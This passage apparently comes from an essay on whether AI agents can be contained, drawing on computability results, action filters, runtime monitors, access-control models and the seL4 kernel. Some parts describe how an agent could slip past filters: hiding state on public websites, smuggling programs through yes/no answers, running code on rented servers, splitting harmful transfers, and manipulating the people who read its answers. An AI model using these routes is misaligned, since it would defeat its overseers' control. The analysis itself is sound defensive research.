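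The card game Magic: The Gathering is another example. *Magic* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes a universal Turing machine built from a tournament-legal 60-card deck. Creatures serve as the tape. A creature's type, such as Aetherborn or Sliver, stands for one of 18 symbols, and its strength shows how far it is from the square the machine is reading. To read that square, a player casts a spell that weakens every creature by 2, which kills only the creature on that square. Other cards create a new creature whenever one of a certain type dies, and players can change the types named on these cards by using further cards. A card that creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies then means "if you read symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".

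After the set-up, neither player has any choices left. The first player wins if the machine halts. Otherwise the game continues forever, which the rules count as a draw. So no algorithm can determine the outcome of every such game.

Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, prove a similar result for a newer card game, within a single turn. Their result is weaker in one respect, because it requires the player to choose a particular strategy and the opponent not to interfere. They allow only strategies that depend on the state of the game. Otherwise a player could run a Turing machine outside the game and concede if it halted, just as HaltHarm does harm if the program it runs halts, and the outcome would be undecidable for trivial reasons.

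These set-ups would hardly ever arise in ordinary play, but a safety guarantee has to cover every input the developer permits, including carefully prepared ones. A developer who allowed "only rows of 0s and 1s" or "only descriptions of card games" might not have excluded anything.

For an agent built on a language model, ordinary English raises the same problem. "Start with 27, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat until you reach 1" is both a sentence and a program. A filter that removed computer code from the agent's messages would let it through. Lewandowski and colleagues relied on the same ability to follow instructions given as text when they used a system prompt to make Llama apply the rules of a universal system.

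### Simple input formats

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is an approach to computer security that starts from this problem. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* attributes the insecurity of the internet to improvised code for handling inputs. The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* include the slogan "Every input is a program" and add that judging programs is very hard unless they are very simple.

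The remedy is to define valid inputs exactly, in a format simple enough for a small program to recognise. That program checks each message before the rest of the software uses it, and rejects anything that doesn't fit. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of format in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. A checker with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the simpler kind, such as a date written as eight digits. The other kind allows nested brackets, so the checker also needs a stack to track which ones are open. If the nested format is also unambiguous in a suitable sense, an algorithm can decide whether two definitions describe the same format, which helps when two programs must interpret a message in the same way.

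Taylor Hornby objected on the LangSec mailing list that a simple format makes it easy to check whether an input fits, but does not make behaviour decidable. The set of all strings is a format of the simplest kind, since a checker can accept everything. There is also a Turing-complete programming language with just eight symbols, and recognising its programs takes little more than matching brackets.

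Hornby is right about this, and the remedy must also require the software to do something simple with the messages it accepts. Sassaman and colleagues partly allow for this requirement, writing that a correct program must determine whether a message is valid in form and whether it leads to a valid change of state.

A language model that reads English can't meet this standard, because no grammar of English determines what the model will do. But a developer could have one component read the free text and pass only a form, with three fields of ten options each, to a second component that acts on it. The second component has 1,000 possible inputs, and the developer can test them all, provided that component keeps no memory of earlier forms. A misleading email could still cause the first component to choose the wrong options, but it couldn't make the second do anything outside the 1,000 tested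 cases. However, many useful requests don't fit on a form.

### Cohen's work on viruses

Cohen studied the same trade-off in the 1980s. He defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he argued that detecting viruses is undecidable for much the same reason as halting. A program can run any proposed detector on its own text and infect other programs if and only if the detector classifies it as harmless.

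The definition also covers some useful software. A compiler, which translates programs into a form computers can run, counts as a virus when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself.

The threat was also practical. In 1983 Cohen tested a virus, with permission, on a shared university computer. In each of five trials, it gained full control of the system within an hour, and the average time was less than half an hour.

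Since he could not rely on detection, Cohen asked which features of a system allow a virus to spread. He identified three: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the system can interpret information as a program. Removing or limiting any of these gives some protection, at a price:

- Users who share nothing can't infect one another, but they can't benefit from one another's work either.
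- A system can limit how far information travels. In one of Cohen's schemes, every file has a number that goes up by one each time somebody shares it, and files above a certain number become unusable.
- A system can limit what it does with information. If its only function is to display files, no file can infect it. Cohen thought this might suit electronic mail, but not a computer on which people develop software.

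Limits on sharing tend to become stricter over time. Tracking exactly which information has influenced which file takes too much computation, so a practical system has to overestimate how far information has spread. Each overestimate blocks some harmless sharing, and Cohen expected such systems to move towards complete isolation.

He also pointed out that protecting an interpreter from changes is not enough. Even if nobody can alter a BASIC interpreter, for example, people can still write viruses in BASIC for it to run. For the same reason, freezing a language model's weights doesn't stop text from acting as a program when the model reads it.

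Alfonseca and colleagues treat restrictions on input as useless for a superintelligence. Cohen's analysis suggests instead that each restriction removes some risk and some usefulness. He concluded that general sharing may be incompatible with security against viruses.

### An agent's notes are input too

Restricting messages from outside achieves little if an agent can write itself unlimited notes. A Turing machine is a finite controller plus a tape. Without the tape, it has only a fixed amount of memory, like a language model with a limited context window. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats an agent's model and its memory as separate parts.

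*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a language model as the controller. The software around the model keeps a store of named values. In each cycle it fetches a prompt from the store, gives it to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, picks out any new values from the model's answer, and saves them. Each state of the 15-state universal machine has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the model's answer moves the machine one square to the right, then selects the prompt for state B if the symbol was 0, or the prompt for A again if it was 1. The software does only simple pattern matching and counting, so it isn't itself doing the work of a universal machine.

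The notes must be able to grow to whatever length the computation requires. *Neural Paging* (2026) states a theorem that an agent can simulate any Turing machine if its external memory grows with the length of its input. Read literally, this condition is too weak, because some machines need far more tape than any limit based on input length would allow.

An agent that keeps notes could also get around a strict limit on what each message may contain. Turing's code turns every program into a whole number, so an agent that accepts only whole numbers could still receive a program. Even an agent that accepts only "yes" or "no" could write down a long series of answers, read them as the binary digits of such a number, and run the program. The two conditions on S therefore have to cover everything the agent has received and stored, not just each message.

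Limiting the length of the notes would help, but a strict format wouldn't, because the 15-state machine needs only 0s and 1s on its tape. Suppose that an agent has a fixed number of bits of memory, including its notes, and that each message comes from a finite list. The developer can start with the agent's initial state and repeatedly add every state that one more message could lead to, until no new states appear. If the agent does no harm in any of these states, it is safe however many messages it receives. A computer can search the roughly one billion states possible with 30 bits, but 300 bits allow far too many.

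The limit also has to cover places the developer may not think of as memory. If an agent can post on a public website and read the page the next day, it can store information there, even if the developer erases all its files every night.

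## Limiting what the agent can do

Even if an agent can run any program and store any notes, a developer can still limit its actions. When the containment preprint appeared in 2016, one reader on an internet forum imagined a world in which the only way to harm humans is to press a big red button. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer with access to the button will press it, since the computer might press it only if some program halts. But whatever program a computer runs, it can't press the button if it has no access to it, or if a device inside the computer blows it up when it gets too close.

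The safe computer can be a universal machine. Like agent A, it is harmless because of what it cannot do, so nobody has to work out what it will compute. The forum reader admitted that real machines are hard to isolate from everything that could act as the button. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the extreme option of keeping a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but warn that complete isolation would sacrifice the superintelligence's benefits. An agent that is both useful and safe has to affect the world in some ways but not in others.

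### Checking each output

An action filter is a separate component that passes or blocks each action before it takes effect. Melo and colleagues propose one based on their judge. Suppose an agent M receives an input i and produces an output M(i). The judge J(i, o) returns TRUE if output o is acceptable for input i. The designers also choose a default output d(i) for each input, which the judge accepts. The filtered agent F works as follows:

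- If J(i, M(i)) is TRUE, then F(i) = M(i).
- If J(i, M(i)) is FALSE, then F(i) = d(i).

It is easy to prove that the judge accepts every output of F. If F(i) is M(i), the judge has already accepted it. If F(i) is d(i), the judge accepts it because the designers chose d to guarantee this. The proof does not depend on how M works, so it holds even if M is a universal machine or a network that nobody understands.

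Agent B, for example, runs any program it receives and carries out HarmHumans if the program halts. Suppose B can carry out HarmHumans only by sending a request through the filter, and the judge always rejects that request. The filtered version of B then never harms anyone, even though no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether B will make the request.

The guarantee has several conditions:

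- The judge is a program that always halts.
- The judge is correct, so it never accepts a harmful output.
- Every input has an acceptable default output, which the filter can compute.
- All of M's outputs go through the filter, and M cannot change the filter.

Melo and colleagues also require M to halt, because the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. If a missing output is harmless, safety doesn't depend on M halting. If someone is waiting for an answer, the designers can set a deadline after which the filter gives the default output.

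Correctness is the hardest condition to meet. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which developers train to detect and block harmful outputs from language models. A trained judge can make mistakes, so the proof guarantees only that the judge accepted each output, not that the output was harmless. Someone could also use the same construction to make a system worse, by installing a judge that accepts only harmful outputs.

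Even so, judging a proposed action, such as setting the heating to 20 degrees, is often easier than solving the harm problem, because the judge doesn't need to know how the agent chose the action.

### Monitoring a program as it runs

Some rules are about sequences of actions, so a filter needs memory to enforce them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break a rule. He described such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them.

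One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which could prevent it from leaking private data. The automaton has two states:

- In the state "no file read", it allows every step. If the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the other state.
- In the state "file read", it allows every step except sending a message.

This monitor needs only one bit of memory, however complicated the program is. It never has to predict whether the program will try to send a message, because it can wait until the program tries.

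Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. The rule about messages is a safety property, but the rule that every customer who pays eventually receives the goods is not, because the goods could still arrive however long the customer has waited. After a payment, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

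A monitor can't enforce every safety property either. Suppose no user may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because the user's wait continues. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeded the limit. So a monitor could prevent a medical agent from giving too large a dose, but could not ensure that the agent gave the right dose on time.

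Monitors can't enforce an exact ban on leaking information either. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show this. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages, but that also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

Like Melo and colleagues' filter, Schneider's monitors depend on certain conditions. The monitor must be able to stop the program, the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the designers must identify every way of doing what the rule forbids. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

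### Rules that are enforceable but undecidable

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitoring with analysing or rewriting a program before it runs. They require an analysis to finish and give the right verdict on every program, so analysis can enforce only decidable rules.

Their example of a rule that needs no such analysis protects the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Suppose the boot sector occupies cells 0 to 511, and no program may write to them. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will obey, because a program could run another program first and write to cell 0 only if that one halts. But a monitor can enforce the rule by checking the cell number before each write and blocking every write to those cells. It never interferes with a program that obeys.

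HaltHarm has the same structure, with HarmHumans in place of the forbidden write. If HarmHumans is the only harmful operation, a monitor that blocks it will stop HaltHarm before its second line if T halts, and will never intervene if T runs forever. The monitor therefore prevents the harm without solving the harm problem, even though HaltHarm is the example used to prove that problem undecidable. The Control function in the containment argument can't work this way, because it must decide whether to allow a program before the program starts.

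Rewriting can enforce some rules that monitoring can't. A rewriter must turn every program into one that obeys the rule, without changing the behaviour of programs that already obey it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a folder containing a secret file, and a rule that programs must behave exactly as they would if the file weren't there. A monitor might run two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and compare them. But the copies could take different numbers of steps to do the same thing, so the monitor might have to wait forever for one to catch up.

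A rewriter can change the program so that every list of the folder's contents leaves out the secret file. The program then can't react to the file, and its behavior stays the same if it would have ignored the file anyway, so nobody has to find out which it would have done.

The table compares the three methods on four rules that Hamlen and colleagues discuss.

| Rule | Analysis in advance | Monitoring | Rewriting |
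|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if the secret file weren't there | No | No | Yes |
| It halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

A monitor can detect every violation of a rule and still detect some too late. Suppose a service lends a device to one program at a time and has no way to take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the device, the service lends it to another. The rule is that a program must not use the device after announcing this. A monitor can detect when the first program breaks the rule, but by then a second program may be using the device too. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the first program would ever use the device again, which is undecidable. Hamlen and colleagues point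 out that earlier definitions wrongly counted rules like this as enforceable.

### Who can gain access to what

An agent's permissions may change while it works, for example when someone shares a folder with it. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a computer's owner can work out in advance who might gain access to what.

They represented permissions as a table with a row for each process (a running program) and a column for each file or process. Each cell lists the rights, such as "read" or "own", that the row's process has over the column's file or process. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command checks that a process owns a file and then gives another process the right to read it. The table is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that doesn't already contain it.

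Safety in this sense is undecidable. Harrison and colleagues proved this by using the table to simulate a Turing machine. A chain of processes, each owning the next, represents the squares of the tape. Each process has a right over itself that stands for the symbol on its square, and the process at the machine's current position also has one for the machine's state. The commands carry out the machine's rules and add a process whenever the machine needs another square. The right for the final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. If the machine is universal, the question is undecidable even for one fixed set of commands, because the starting table can vary.

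But if each command performs only one operation, such as creating a process or adding a right, an algorithm can decide whether a table is safe. A single command then can't both create a process and give it rights, so it can't extend the chain in one step. Harrison and colleagues showed that if a leak is possible, a fairly short sequence of commands can produce one, so an algorithm can search for that sequence.

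In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected a mistake in this proof that several textbooks had repeated. The proof assumed that commands that delete rights could never help cause a leak, but under the original definition, deleting a right and then putting it back counts as a leak. The result still holds with the corrected proof.

The restriction to one operation per command is severe. In Harrison and colleagues' model of Unix, even creating a file takes two operations, because the command must also record the owner. They also showed that safety is decidable if commands can't create anything, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

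These results don't depend on how intelligent the processes are, because the definition of safety covers every sequence of commands. If a table is safe for a right, even a superintelligent process can't use the commands to spread that right, though it might find a flaw in the software that enforces the rules. The undecidability comes from the rules for changing permissions, and designers can choose simpler rules.

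Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". They thought it meant only that researchers had to consider restricted or individual cases. CSER gave much the same answer to the containment argument 45 years later.

### Isolation in the seL4 kernel

Researchers have since proved that seL4, a real operating system kernel, enforces limits on the programs it runs. It is a microkernel, which provides only a few basic services, such as memory management and communication between programs. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove two properties of the kernel's C code. A program can change data only if it has permission, and it can't gain or pass on permissions beyond the limits the designers have set.

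Their example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks at a time and must prevent information from passing between them. The part that carries the data runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, far too many to verify. But the designers never give any one running copy of Linux access to both networks. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys that copy and starts a new one. The proofs about seL4 establish limits on what Linux can change, so no one has to examine its code.

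Linux can run any program, so this system is universal. The proofs don't conflict with Rice's theorem because they are about one kernel, and the programs that run on it are its inputs. In the terms used earlier, the kernel accepts any program as input but lets no program direct every action.

The designers still have to divide permissions sensibly. If one program had complete control over another, separating them would be pointless. The router manager has access to both networks, so the proofs don't limit it enough, and someone has to verify separately that it behaves correctly.

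The proofs also rest on assumptions about the rest of the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including these:

- The hardware works correctly.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's own instructions, are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

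The kernel also has a proof of confidentiality, but the proof doesn't cover timing channels. A program could leak a secret by being slow to signal a 1 and fast to signal a 0.

According to the seL4 developers, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found small defects in every category of unverified code. This suggests that the proofs are reliable and that problems are more likely to come from the assumptions.

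All this still falls far short of proving harmlessness. The kernel can stop Linux from reaching the second network, but it can't identify dangerous messages that Linux sends over the first.

### Exact and one-sided checks

The Control function in the containment argument must allow a program to run if and only if it is harmless. A one-sided check, by contrast, never approves an unsafe program but may reject safe ones. The Linux eBPF verifier, for example, aims to check memory safety this way.

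Let S be the set of safe actions and A the set of actions that a filter allows. The filter is exact if A = S, and one-sided if every action in A is also in S. If S is undecidable, no exact filter always halts, but many one-sided filters do, such as one that allows only the actions on a short list of safe ones.

So there is no best one-sided filter. If a filter always halts, then A is decidable and can't equal S. Some safe action must be missing from A, and adding it gives a better filter that still always halts and is still one-sided. Developers can therefore keep improving a filter forever, as long as they can find more actions they know to be safe.

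A one-sided filter can be good enough. For example, the greatest load a crane can safely lift may depend on the wind, the ground and the age of the cable. Suppose engineers know that any load under two tonnes is safe in all permitted conditions. A filter that allows only these loads will block some three-tonne lifts that would have been safe, but the engineers don't have to work out which heavier lifts are safe.

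A filter that blocks everything is also one-sided, so Alfonseca and colleagues have good reason to demand more than safety. But an agent could be very useful even if its filter sometimes blocked a harmless action, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule out such a filter.

### Harm that a filter can miss

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is harmless by itself. Suppose a filter allows an agent to make bank transfers of up to £1,000. The agent could empty an account of a million pounds in a thousand transfers. A monitor that kept a running total could prevent this, but only if its designers had thought to limit the total. Melo and colleagues recognise that a guarantee about each output of a language model may not hold for an agent that calls the model in a loop, because the judge checks only one output at a time.

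Harm may also appear long after the action that caused it. If an agent releases an insect to control a pest, the insect might damage other crops ten years later, when nobody can remove it. As with the lent device, a monitor that waits for the violation will act too late. The judge has to predict the consequences before the release, or forbid actions that nobody can undo.

People can cause harm by acting on messages that the filter allows. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that even restricting an AI to a minimal communication channel can't fully guarantee safety. They also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI that only answers questions could manipulate the people who ask them. Roman Yampolskiy has suggested limiting such an AI to "yes" and "no". That would make manipulation harder, but 20 such answers can still pick out one of about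 a million options, so people who used them to decide which of a million chemicals to manufacture would be letting the AI choose.

To catch this kind of harm, a judge would have to consider who would read a message and what they would do, as well as the text itself. Checking the answer independently before acting on it would help, though for some questions this may be as hard as finding the answer.

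The harm problem becomes undecidable again if an agent can run programs on computers outside the filter. An agent might ask to rent a server and run a program there. Renting the server is a single action, but whether it is harmful depends on everything the program will do. Judging every such request correctly would require solving the harm problem, which Theorem 1 shows is impossible.

A one-sided judge could refuse all these requests. It could instead allow only programs that come with a proof of safety, or require the server to send all the program's actions through the same filter. The agent might still find less obvious ways to get a program run elsewhere, such as emailing it to a colleague or publishing it as a free app.

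Finally, blocking an action can itself be harmful, as when a filter stops a self-driving car on a railway crossing. Melo and colleagues' proof requires an acceptable default for every input, but in some situations there may not be one. The designers would then have to keep the agent out of those situations by blocking earlier actions too.

### The cost of containment

Gumbau Mezquita argues that every way of containing a general AI has a structural cost. His list includes shielding, which surrounds the agent with a monitor whose rules are simple enough to be decidable, and boxing, which cuts the agent off from outside networks and from any equipment it could use to act. In his view, each measure must give up exactly one of three things:

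- generality, meaning the range of ways in which the agent can change itself or of actions that the monitor's rules can describe;
- a limit on how long checking takes;
- exactness, meaning that the check makes no mistakes.

This list of drawbacks is useful, but "exactly one" is too strong. A badly designed filter could both reject safe actions and take unlimited time. Some tasks don't need what a filter gives up. For example, the boot-sector monitor is fast, makes no mistakes, and lets a program compute anything. Its rule covers only writes to one part of a disk, which is all the task requires.

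A filter also partly addresses his objection that a supervisor can test an agent on only finitely many inputs, because the filter checks every output as it occurs, even if nobody has tested that version of the agent. If the filter also blocks anything its rules don't describe, an unfamiliar action can't get through just because the designers didn't think of it.

Blocking unfamiliar actions makes the agent less useful, and how much this matters depends on its job. A crane controller would lose a few heavy lifts. An agent researching a new epidemic might need to run unfamiliar software, write to strangers and order laboratory supplies. If the filter couldn't assess any of these actions and so blocked them all, the agent could do little except read.
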